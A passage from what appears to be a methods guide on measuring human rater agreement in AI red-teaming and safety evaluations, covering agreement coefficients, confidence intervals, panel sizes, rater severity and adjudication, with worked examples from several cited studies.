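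Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) also used AC1 in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*. Their test, RedVox, measures how speech models respond to harmful and stereotyping requests in five languages. To check an automated judge, two native speakers per language labelled 50 responses, for a total of 250 across the five languages. AC1 was 0.95 for whether a response was related to the request, but the final labels counted only nine responses as unrelated. Two annotators who labelled responses as unrelated at random, at that same rate, would have an AC1 of about 0.93. An AC1 of 0.95 also implies roughly a dozen disagreements, which is more than the nine responses labelled unrelated.

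Savoldi and colleagues found an AC1 of 0.65 for safety with the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and 0.78 when they merged the last two. Many disagreements may therefore have been about whether a response was controversial or unsafe. But the 0.78 does not show how often the second annotator confirmed an "unsafe" label, which a developer would need to know before acting on one annotator's report.

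The ratings in *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) bunch at the harmful end of the scale. Four researchers rated 40 responses from 1 to 5, half produced with an automated attack called SALSA and half with an older attack. An automated judge had already classed all 40 as successful attacks, so the sample contained few harmless responses, if any. Rajput and Subramanyam chose AC2 with quadratic weights because the ratings of the SALSA responses were concentrated near the top, which would have lowered kappa.

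AC2 for harmfulness ratings was 0.90 with SALSA and 0.64 with the older attack. Rajput and Subramanyam suggest that the older attack's responses were harder to judge because they only partly complied with the request. This is plausible, but AC2 also tends to rise when ratings bunch together, even if the raters are no better at telling responses apart. Reporting the average point difference between two raters for each attack would show how much closer together the SALSA ratings were. Neither that figure nor AC2 would show whether the raters could rank the SALSA responses by harm.

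### Refusals and the lowest harm rating

In red teaming, scores often bunch at the bottom of the scale because models refuse many requests. A rater who gives a refusal the lowest harm rating may mean that the model declined, that the response was harmless, or both.

Van Doren and Ford asked their raters to flag refusals among the responses they rated 1. When the researchers treated refusals as a separate level 0, the most common disagreement was between 0 and 1. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, this accounted for more than half of all disagreements. In these cases, the raters agreed that the response was harmless and disagreed only about whether it was a complete refusal.

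A follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), added four newer models and brought the total to 82,256 ratings. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Ratings of 1, including refusals | Refusals | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 63% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 13% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
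| GPT-5 | 73% | 0.4% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 2% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The raters look far more consistent on Pixtral 12B than on Claude Sonnet 3.5 when measured by alpha, but less consistent when measured by AC2. Ford and colleagues explain that most disagreements about the Claude models and GPT-5 were between neighbouring levels, whereas those about the Pixtral models were larger. That accounts for Claude Sonnet 3.5's high AC2, but its low alpha also reflects range restriction, because nearly all of its ratings were at the bottom of the scale.

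If the AC2 weights were quadratic, raters who scored Claude's responses at random, in the same proportions as the real ratings, would have an AC2 of about 0.9. For Pixtral, the figure would be below 0.3. The observed 0.96 for Claude is therefore only slightly better than chance, while the 0.77 for Pixtral is much better. Although the raters' scores were closer together for Claude, their scores for Pixtral are much stronger evidence that they could tell more harmful responses from less harmful ones.

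The treatment of refusals probably changed alpha as well. Both studies report alpha for the same four older models, apparently from the same 47,408 ratings, but some of the figures differ. Alpha rose from 0.82 in the first study to 0.94 in the second for GPT-4o, fell from 0.53 to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and stayed at 0.69 for Pixtral 12B, which rarely refused. This suggests that only one of the two analyses counted refusals as a separate level. Claude's 64% exact agreement in the second study supports this, because if refusals had counted as 1s, 89% of the ratings would have been identical and pairs of raters would have agreed at least 79% of the time.

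The second study also reports refusals inconsistently. According to its text, the Claude models refused most often, but its table shows a much higher rate for GPT-4o. Frequent refusals are therefore a doubtful explanation for the low agreement on Claude, though disagreement about what counts as a refusal may still have contributed.

Testers can avoid this confusion by asking separately whether the model refused and how harmful its response was. A model that argues against a stereotype has not refused, but its response may be exactly what the developer wants. Savoldi and colleagues collected refusal labels, with an AC1 of 0.70, but left them out of their main results.

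### Checks for bunched scores

Testers should plot the scores before computing any coefficient. A bar chart for each rater shows which scores the rater never used. A scatter plot of one rater's scores against another's, with overlapping points moved slightly apart, shows where the agreement comes from. The scatter plot for A and B in the ten-output example has four equal-sized clumps in the lower left, with no upward trend among them, and one clump far away in the upper right.

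Testers should report agreement on each label, and the number of verdicts it is based on, alongside any overall coefficient. With more than two raters, they can calculate, for each "harmful" verdict, the share of the other raters who gave the same verdict. An agreement of 0.33 based on 12 verdicts is very uncertain, but it is still a reason not to take an AC1 of 0.91 as proof that the panel reliably finds harmful outputs.

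The coefficients should also be recomputed after removing only the outputs that every rater called a refusal. Suppose 60 of the 90 outputs that both raters called safe were refusals. Without them, agreement falls from 92% to 80%, kappa from 0.29 to 0.22 and AC1 from 0.91 to 0.73. Agreement on the harmful label stays at 0.33, because outputs that both raters call safe do not enter its formula.

Computing the coefficients separately for mild, moderate and severe outputs shows whether the panel can rank outputs within each band. Testers should not define the bands by the panel's own average, because this can create artificial disagreement. In the ten-output example, outputs 2 to 7 have averages between 1.3 and 1.7 across A, B and C. The correlation between each pair of raters is −0.33 within that band, but 0 across all eight mild outputs. It is negative within the band because an output's average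 stays near the middle only if one rater's high score comes with another's low score. Defining the bands by a preliminary score from an automated judge, or from people outside the panel, avoids this problem.

Finally, testers should remove the most extreme outputs and see how far the coefficient moves. Removing them one at a time may not be enough. Without output 9, the correlation between A and B is still 0.84, because output 10 also raises it, and only removing both brings it down to 0. Testers should remove the whole cluster and report the coefficient with and without it. The severe outputs still belong in the safety results, since they may be the most important ones.

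## How much a small panel can show

An ICC of 0.91 for raters A, B and C can support two claims. The first is that these three people would also score other outputs of the same kind consistently. The second is that other raters recruited and trained in the same way would too. Collecting more outputs makes the first claim more certain, but the second also depends on the number of raters, and three is very few.

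### Three raters and many outputs

Severity shows the difference most clearly. In the panel of A, B and D, rater D scores one point higher on average than the other two. Suppose a tester wants the average score of a large population of outputs, and estimates it from *n* outputs that the same *k* raters have all scored. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from chance in sampling. Under the score model, its square is

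σₒ²/*n* + σₑ²/(*nk*) + σₛ²/*k*

The first two terms shrink as *n* grows, but the severity term depends only on the number of raters. The tester can leave it out if they want only the average these three raters would give. For A, B and D, the estimated variances are 2.18 for outputs, 0.22 for the remainder and 0.31 for severity, which gives the standard errors below.

| Number of outputs | Average for these three raters | Average for all raters like them |
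|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Even the 0.31 is very uncertain, because it comes from three people. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Suppose the tester has so many outputs that each rater's severity is known exactly, and that severities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). With three raters, the interval for the severity variance still runs from 0.27 to about 40 times the estimate. With ten raters, it runs from 0.47 to 3.3 times the estimate.

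Simulations show how imprecisely a small panel can estimate the ICC. *Comparison of confidence interval methods for an intra-class correlation coefficient (ICC)* (Ionan, Polley and colleagues, 2014) simulated three laboratories, which stand in for raters, measuring the same 48 samples. The true absolute-agreement ICC was 0.70. When severity caused nearly all the disagreement, the better methods gave intervals with an average width of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When severity caused almost none of it, the average width was 0.37. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) tried up to eight raters and 100 participants, also with a true ICC of 0.70. If the severity variance was at least as large as the remainder variance, no method gave an average width below 0.2.

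### Intervals for the ten-output example

The standard interval for the consistency ICC starts from the ratio of two mean squares, *M*ₒ/*M*ₑ. If output effects and remainders are normally distributed, statisticians know how much this ratio varies by chance. For A, B and C, the calculation has three steps:

1. The ratio is 6.76/0.22, or 30.4 before rounding.
2. With ten outputs and three raters, the tables of the F distribution give factors of 2.93 and 3.70. Dividing the ratio by the first gives 10.4, and multiplying it by the second gives 112.
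3. The formula (*F* − 1)/(*F* + *k* − 1) turns each of these values of *F* into an ICC, which gives 0.76 and 0.97.

With 100 outputs and the same ICC, the interval would be 0.87 to 0.93. It would also apply to other raters like A, B and C, but only if all such raters had the same remainder variance. Data from three raters can't establish this, because the next recruit may be far more careless.

An interval for absolute agreement also has to allow for severity. One method, the generalized confidence interval, draws random values for the variances that are compatible with the observed mean squares and calculates the ICC from each draw. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from at least 100,000 draws. In the simulations by Mondal and colleagues, it contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time in every scenario. For A, B and D, whose absolute-agreement ICC is 0.80, the interval runs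 from about 0.14 to 0.94. For A, B and C, it runs from 0.78 to 0.98, but only because the three raters' averages are exactly equal, which is weak evidence that other raters' averages would match. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* notes that comparisons of these methods have concerned two-sided intervals. A tester who reports only a lower limit therefore can't assume that it will be equally accurate.

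All these intervals assume normal distributions, but the ten-output example has eight mild outputs, two severe ones and nothing in between. Ionan and colleagues found that no method worked well with few raters and markedly non-normal data. In their most skewed simulations with three laboratories, the better methods' 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% to 93% of the time. A normality test would often have missed this problem, because 55% of the simulated datasets passed it.

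### Resampling the outputs

The bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution. The tester draws ten outputs at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some outputs can appear more than once and others not at all. Each output keeps its three scores. The tester calculates the ICC for this resample, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

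In the bootstrap for raters A, B and C, each draw has a 0.8 probability of picking one of the eight mild outputs, so about 11% of resamples (0.8¹⁰) contain neither output 9 nor output 10. In these resamples the ICC is close to zero on average, because the three raters' scores for the mild outputs are unrelated. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from slightly below zero to about 0.97.

If the tester drew the outputs at random, the bootstrap interval better reflects the uncertainty. Another batch of ten might well contain no severe output, and the panel would then look useless. The standard interval of 0.76 to 0.97 doesn't allow for this, because it is based on a bell curve, which has no isolated clump that a sample can miss. But if the tester deliberately included two severe outputs, each resample should consist of eight draws from the mild outputs and two from the severe ones. The ICC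 then stays above 0.8 in every resample.

### Resampling the raters

A tester who wants to generalize to other raters might resample the raters in the same way. This works badly with three raters, partly because there are only ten possible combinations: all three raters, one rater three times (three ways), or one rater twice and another once (six ways). More repetitions can't add new combinations, so the ends of the interval depend on a handful of values. With five raters there are 126 combinations, and with eight there are 6,435.

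Second, a resample can include the same rater more than once, and those copies always agree. Any two of raters A, B and C give the same score to 60% of the outputs. If a resample contains A twice and B once, one of its three pairs agrees 100% of the time, which raises the average to 73%. Only 22% of resamples contain all three raters, and no resample gives an average below 60%. Agreement averaged over all resamples is also 73%, so the bootstrap makes the panel look more consistent than it is. Leaving out pairs of copies removes this bias, but the tester still has scores from only three people.

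Resampling raters makes more sense with a large panel. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used a dataset in which 123 people all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. They resampled the conversations and the raters independently and kept each rater's scores together, so a harsh rater stayed harsh on every conversation.

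### Reporting on three raters

Leave-one-out prediction gives three results, one each for raters A, B and C. They are not independent, because each rater's scores serve once as the target and twice as part of the predictor, and all three results use the same ten outputs. When the tester drops outputs 9 and 10, all three values of R² fall from 0.86 to −0.5. A tester who treated the results as independent would calculate the standard error of their average from how much they differ. Since they are identical, this standard error would be 0, which would wrongly imply that the average has no uncertainty.

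Even three independent results would be weak evidence about other raters. Suppose the tester instead compares each rater with an outside reference standard, and all three pass. If only 37% of similar raters would pass, all three raters on a panel would still pass about one time in twenty.

The simplest way for testers to deal with this is to show every rater's result and leave out the standard error of the average.

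The tester can also treat the raters as fixed, limiting the claim to these three people. The tester then resamples only the outputs, and the interval shows how much the results might change with other outputs. This is enough if the same three people will score the whole exercise.

If other people will do the scoring, the tester can fit a model with rater effects, such as the score model, and estimate how much severity varies among raters. But a model can't make up for having too few raters. Ionan and colleagues tested Bayesian models, which combine the data with a prior assumption about the variances. With three laboratories, 48 samples and priors meant to be neutral, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time, even though they were wider than those of the other methods. Their best guess was that Bayesian models need about eight raters to perform as well as the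 other methods. With fewer, a tester could base the prior on earlier panels and report how much the result changes with a different prior.

### Grouped outputs

The calculations so far treat outputs as independent, but red-team outputs often come in groups. Ten responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the tenth adds less information than a response to a new prompt. The same applies to outputs from one conversation, one attacker or one model.

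The design effect measures the loss. If every group contains *m* outputs and the correlation between two scores from the same group is δ, grouping multiplies the variance of the average score by

1 + (*m* − 1)δ

Suppose a tester collects 200 outputs from 20 prompts, ten from each, and δ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 outputs give about as much information on the average score as 36 independent outputs would (200/5.5). If the attack success rate is 20%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, but a calculation that ignores the grouping by prompt gives about 5.5.

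Generating more outputs from the same 20 prompts hardly helps. Even 2,000 outputs would be equivalent to only 40 independent ones, up from 36. Using more prompts helps much more, since 200 outputs from 100 prompts would be equivalent to 133 independent ones.

The design effect for an agreement coefficient can differ from the one for an average score. It depends on whether disagreements cluster, as they do when a prompt is ambiguous and the raters disagree about every response to it. A tester who uses the bootstrap doesn't have to calculate the design effect separately, but does have to resample whole groups of outputs that share a prompt. With 20 prompts, this means drawing 20 prompts with replacement, taking all the outputs for each, and computing the coefficient. If outputs 9 and 10 in the ten-output example shared a prompt and the other eight had one each, there would be nine groups, and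 the share of resamples with no severe output would rise from 11% to 35% (8/9 to the ninth power).

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a study of AI agents that operate smartphone apps. They presented eight models with the same risky moments, such as a screen asking for payment, so outputs from different models could belong to the same case. Two experts independently labelled a sample of the outputs as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. On 158 representative outputs, they agreed 86.1% of the time and Cohen's kappa was 0.78. Resampling whole cases gave a 95% interval for kappa of 0.69 to 0.87. On 40 borderline outputs, kappa was 0.75, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.91.

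A rough formula that ignores the grouping gives 0.70 to 0.87 for the representative outputs, almost the same interval. The sample probably contained few outputs from the same case, since the full test had 700 cases. The interval for the borderline outputs is wide mainly because there were only 40 of them. Both intervals treat the two experts as fixed, so neither shows how well another pair would agree.

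### How many raters a panel needs

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much a panel gains from averaging its scores. With *k* raters, the panel-mean reliability is

ρₖ = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

This is the expression under the square root in the formula for an ideal grader's correlation, rearranged.

Suppose ρ is 0.27, roughly the single-rater figure for the three psychiatrists in the study of chatbot responses by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Three raters then reach 0.81/1.54, or about 0.53, so nearly half the variance in the panel's averages is still noise. To find how many raters are needed for a target reliability *r*, the tester solves the formula for *k*:

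*k* = *r*(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − *r*))

For a target of 0.8 this gives 10.8, so the panel needs eleven raters. A target of 0.9 would take 25.

The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimate of ρ. If a pilot study gives an interval of 0.20 to 0.34, a reliability of 0.8 could require anywhere from 8 to 16 raters. The formula also assumes that the new raters are as careful as the old ones and that their remainders are independent. A tester who will compare scores from different panels should use ρ_A instead of ρ.

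### More outputs or more raters

A tester who can pay for 300 scores could have one person score each of 300 outputs, or three people score each of 100. Which is better is disputed.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend one rating per output. They studied machine translation, where professional translators mark errors and a formula turns these into scores. Their data cover 181 documents, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13, with three raters for each translation. The team simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They then counted how often a second study preserved the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation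 on half as many documents.

Much of the raters' disagreement about single documents averaged out over many documents. When two raters ranked the German systems on a single document, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.40. When the ranking used all the documents both had rated, it was 0.69. For Chinese, it rose from 0.29 to 0.85.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach the opposite conclusion for most of their measures. They fitted a simulation to existing rating data, such as toxic comments with five ratings each, and generated responses for two imaginary models. One answered exactly as the human raters do, and the other's answers were slightly distorted. With a fixed total number of ratings, the test usually distinguished the models better with more ratings per item, sometimes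 as many as 100. When the measure was the average distance between the model's mean score and the human mean, the test needed at least 25 ratings per item, even with 1,000 items. When the measure was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human mean, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

This simulation treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, removed this assumption by resampling real raters. They again compared a model that answers as people do against a copy with 30% of its responses altered at random. For each measure, they looked for the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant difference and the best number of ratings per item at that total. The table shows four of the results.

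| Data and measure | Total ratings | Ratings per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of conversations, match with the most common label | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| Safety of conversations, distance between label distributions | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toxic comments, match with the most common label | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, distance between label distributions | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

Ignoring who gave each rating made the results look too certain. For toxic comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in matches with the most common label. When the analysis accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, detecting that difference took 2,500 ratings.

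The best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100 across the study, so its general advice to collect more ratings doesn't fit every case. The exact numbers are also uncertain, because each comes from the combination with the lowest of many p-values. The team estimated those p-values from 1,000 simulations, so some combinations may have ranked first by chance. The toxic comments had only five real ratings each, so simulating 20 ratings meant reusing the same five. When the team cut the safety data to five raters, the results resembled those for toxic comments, which suggests that the number of available raters explains part of the difference between the two datasets.

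Much of the dispute comes from the choice of measure. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores. Leaving severity aside, the squared standard error of an average is σₒ²/*n* + σₑ²/(*nk*), where *n* is the number of outputs and *k* is the number of ratings per output. A fixed budget holds *nk* constant, so only the first term can change, and the standard error is smallest when *n* is as large as possible. If σₒ² is 1 and σₑ² is 2.7, which makes ρ 0.27, the standard error is 0.11 with 300 outputs and one rating each, 0.14 with 100 outputs and three ratings each, and 0.21 with 27 outputs and the eleven ratings each needed for a reliability of 0.8.

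Distances between a model's scores and the human average behave differently, because noise in that average adds to every model's measured error. Suppose one automated grader always gives the true score, another is always half a point too high, and human ratings vary around the true score with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The second grader's average error is only 0.10 points larger than the first's when measured against a single human rating, but 0.34 points larger when measured against the mean of 25 ratings. In this case, 100 outputs with 25 ratings each separate the graders better than 2,500 outputs with one rating each.

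The studies also used different data. Riley and colleagues had trained professionals and compared only one rating with two, so their results don't show what ten or a hundred would do. They warn that their advice may not suit non-experts. The other two studies used ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and safety, on which opinions differ, and set out to measure the whole distribution of opinions, which takes many ratings of the same item.

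The case for collecting more outputs is therefore stronger than the case for collecting more ratings per output when a tester is estimating an attack success rate or comparing two models' average harm, provided the added outputs come from new prompts. More ratings per output make sense when the tester has to make decisions about individual outputs or measure how closely an automated grader matches human opinion.

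Neither choice removes the error from rater severity if the same three people do all the scoring. When comparing models, the tester can largely cancel this error by having the same rater score every model's output for a given prompt. In the German data of Riley and colleagues, this roughly doubled the stability of the rankings compared with assigning translations without such a rule. This method can't correct an attack success rate for a single model, which needs more raters. The whole panel still has to score a common subset of outputs, because agreement can't be computed from one rating per output.

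## Finding out why raters disagree

Collecting more scores makes an average more precise but doesn't show why the raters disagreed, and the remedy depends on the reason. A harsh rater needs a different correction from a careless one, and a disagreement about values may not need correcting.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different severity | One rater scores nearly every common output higher or lower than colleagues do | Subtract the difference, or estimate it with a statistical model |
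| Different use of the scale | Raters rank the outputs alike, but one keeps to the middle or the ends of the scale | Show an example output for each score, or model each rater's use of the scale |
| Unclear criterion | Disagreement is concentrated on one kind of output, and the raters' reasons show that they read the instructions differently | Rewrite the criterion and score new outputs |
| Missing expertise | Disagreement is concentrated on specialized outputs, and some raters contradict an outside reference | Give those outputs to people with the relevant knowledge |
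| Settled differences of value or professional outlook | Raters repeat their scores and still disagree under a clear criterion, for reasons that fit their scores | Report the groups separately and decide openly whose judgment counts |
| A rater who does not reproduce their own scores | The rater's scores change when the same output comes up again | Average several scores from that rater, shorten the sessions or find another rater |

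Several of these causes can occur at once. A table with one score from each rater for each output can show the first two, but identifying the others requires repeated scores, written reasons or an outside reference.

### Repeated scores

Having raters score the same outputs twice shows how much disagreement there is to explain. A rater's lasting reaction to an output affects both scores equally, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Half the average squared difference therefore estimates the part of the remaining variance that comes from slips.

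Suppose rater A in the ten-output example rescored all ten outputs and changed four scores by one point. The average squared difference would be 0.4 and the slip variance half that, 0.2, which is close to the panel's remainder variance of 0.22. Differences of outlook would then explain almost none of the remainder. If A instead repeated every score without remembering it, A's part of the remainder would be lasting reactions, and it would make sense to ask A for reasons.

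In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses. One person had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The team examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no opinion but have to respond. Another 14 were judgments that the rater had probably made up on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The team attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These labels are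 the researchers' interpretations of the exchanges. The 44 cases also don't show how common such changes are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The simplest way to correct for a rater's severity is to subtract their average difference from colleagues on the outputs they all scored. This works for rater D, who always scores one point above C. It works less well near the ends of the scale, where a harsh rater, for example, can't score any lower, or when raters have scored different sets of outputs.

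The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates the quality of the outputs and the severity of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version that, with letters chosen to avoid those already in use, reads

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − δₘ − *h*ⱼ − τⱼₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives output *i* the score *k* on criterion *m*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. The output's quality is θᵢ, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion is δₘ, and the rater's harshness is *h*ⱼ. The threshold τⱼₖ measures how reluctant the rater is to move from *k* − 1 to *k*. For ratings of harm, θᵢ is harmfulness and *h*ⱼ changes sign.

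When the right-hand side is 0, the two scores are equally likely. If a rater who is one unit harsher scores the same output, the odds of the higher score fall by a factor of 2.72, so the chance of getting it rather than the lower score drops from 50% to 27%. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. A low score from a harsh rater then counts as weaker evidence of a bad output than the same score from a lenient one. The thresholds describe how each rater uses the scale. A rater who avoids extremes gives a 7 only to a superb output and a 1 only to a terrible one, so the thresholds lie far apart.

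Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to the summary ratings mentioned earlier, which covered summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Of the 15 raters, three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. After adjustment for these rater differences, two AI models overtook T5, which had the best raw average of the AI models, and also ranked above the summaries written by people.

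The evidence that the raters differed is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. A simpler model with no rater terms had already raised one of the two winners to just below T5, so the correction for raters cannot explain the whole change. The team fitted the model separately for each source because a joint version could not be estimated. Separate fits have no common zero point unless the analyst links them, and the paper describes no such link. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on. Much the same raters therefore scored every source, so differences in severity should largely have cancelled out when the raw averages were compared. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

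### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Even a perfect correction for severity does not explain why some raters are harsher than others. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, combined scores with interviews to find the reasons. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist independently scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

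The table shows four of the criteria and the pooled result. The ICC is the absolute-agreement form for one rater. The labels A, B and C for the psychiatrists come from the paper and don't refer to the raters in the ten-output example.

| Criterion | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Psychiatrist A's average | Psychiatrist B's average | Psychiatrist C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
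| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All eight, pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

In the interviews, psychiatrist A said they first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled because it comes from coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks, and that neither averaging the scores nor further training would resolve it.

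The scores for boundaries partly support this. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, which fits the stated rule if few responses contained such a reminder. Anyone with the data could check whether the other 28 contained one.

A constant difference in severity between raters can make alpha negative, so the negative alpha doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. If a new rater scored outputs 1 to 8 of the ten-output example exactly two points higher than rater C, each rater's scores would predict the other's perfectly, yet the interval alpha for the pair would be −0.5. The paper also points out that when psychiatrist A gave a 4 for boundaries, psychiatrist C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so C was only slightly more likely to give a 2 when A gave a 4.

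A rough reconstruction from the published averages and counts suggests that severity accounts for 60% to 70% of the variance in the boundaries scores. Without that variance, the ICC would be between 0.2 and 0.3. That is still low, but it means the psychiatrists disagreed much less than the ICC of 0.087 suggests about which responses handled boundaries better.

The wording of the criterion may explain part of the difference in severity. The scoring guide reserves a 4 for responses with a "clear role statement" and describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". It gives no score for a response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, while psychiatrist C insisted on the disclaimer. Asking about disclaimers and overstepping separately would help to find the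 cause. If the two psychiatrists then agreed on what each response contained, they would only be disagreeing about how much a missing disclaimer matters, which is a difference of outlook.

A more serious problem is that Jafari and colleagues' reading of the harm scores contradicts the scoring guide. They treat psychiatrist C's high averages as a sign that C saw the most harm, and cite this as evidence of a unified outlook, but a 5 in the guide means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed the guide, C saw the least harm and B the most. C may have considered the responses harmless but inadequate, which would be coherent but is not the outlook the paper describes.

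The three psychiatrists' average scores for active listening are close together, so severity can explain at most about a fifth of the variance. At least half is in the remainder, which could come from different outlooks applied to particular responses or from slips. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the data cannot separate the two. The interviews took place after the scoring and covered only one person per outlook, which makes it hard to tell a professional outlook from a personal habit.

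It is therefore plausible that the disagreement over boundaries is principled, but this is untested for much of the rest. A better test would be to recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and have them state it before they start. If outlook drives the scores, psychiatrists who share an outlook should agree more with each other than with the rest. Jafari and colleagues also recommend asking for outlooks in advance, and giving the most disputed responses closer human review. In their data, scores differed most for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least for those about ADHD.

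### Adjudicating disputed outputs

Many testers ask an additional person to settle disagreements between raters. *DisaBench*, a test of harms to disabled people, shows how much can depend on that person. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) wrote 175 prompts with the help of people with disabilities and collected 525 responses from three language models. Four annotators with lived experience of disability rated how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5. Two of the annotators then labelled each response harmful or safe.

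On the prompts, the annotators ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. This pattern typically means that some annotators rate more severely than others. On the responses, Cohen's kappa averaged only 0.31. The two results are compatible because each category's rank is based on an average of at least ten prompts, so individual quirks largely cancel out, and differences in severity don't affect the ranks. Both quirks and severity can affect a yes-or-no label for a single response.

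Kappa was lowest for pity (0.09) and for erasure (0.18), meaning ignoring a disability where it is relevant. Kim, Tanase and Mallon argue that this reflects real disagreement among disabled people rather than vague guidelines, because the same guidelines produced agreement on physical harm. But guidelines can be clearer about physical harm than about pity. The two kappas are also very uncertain because they are based on only 33 and 30 responses.

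The annotators disagreed on 143 of the 525 responses. A fifth rater, an expert in red teaming without lived experience of disability, judged 57 of them harmful and 86 safe. The reported harm rate rose from 17.5% (67 of the 382 responses on which both annotators agreed) to 23.6% (124 of all 525), so the two rates cover different sets of responses. If the fifth rater had called every disputed response safe, the rate would have been 12.8%, and if the rater had called them all harmful, it would have been 40%. Counting each dispute as half a harmful response gives 26.4%. The three models ranked the same with and without the disputed responses, so the comparison between them is more secure than the harm rate itself.

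Differences in expertise may have caused some of the disputes, which makes the choice of fifth rater even more important. Kim, Tanase and Mallon report that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. If those annotators were right, adjudication replaced better-informed judgments with less informed ones. The team recommends using several adjudicators in future, which would at least show how much the result depends on who adjudicates.

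In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had two annotators score each red-team conversation on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. If their scores differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations before scoring the conversation, and the team kept all three scores. The third score is not independent, so testers should leave it out of any agreement coefficient, as they should with scores given after a Delphi discussion.

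The annotators' written reasons helped the team identify causes of disagreement that it could not identify from the scores alone. A clearer rule could settle some disagreements, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules. Other disagreements followed group membership. Members of the group under attack judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. They were also more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. This could reflect knowledge that outsiders lack, a lower tolerance for such remarks, or both. The difference between the groups on the stereotype rule was small enough to be due to chance.

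### What predicts a harm rating

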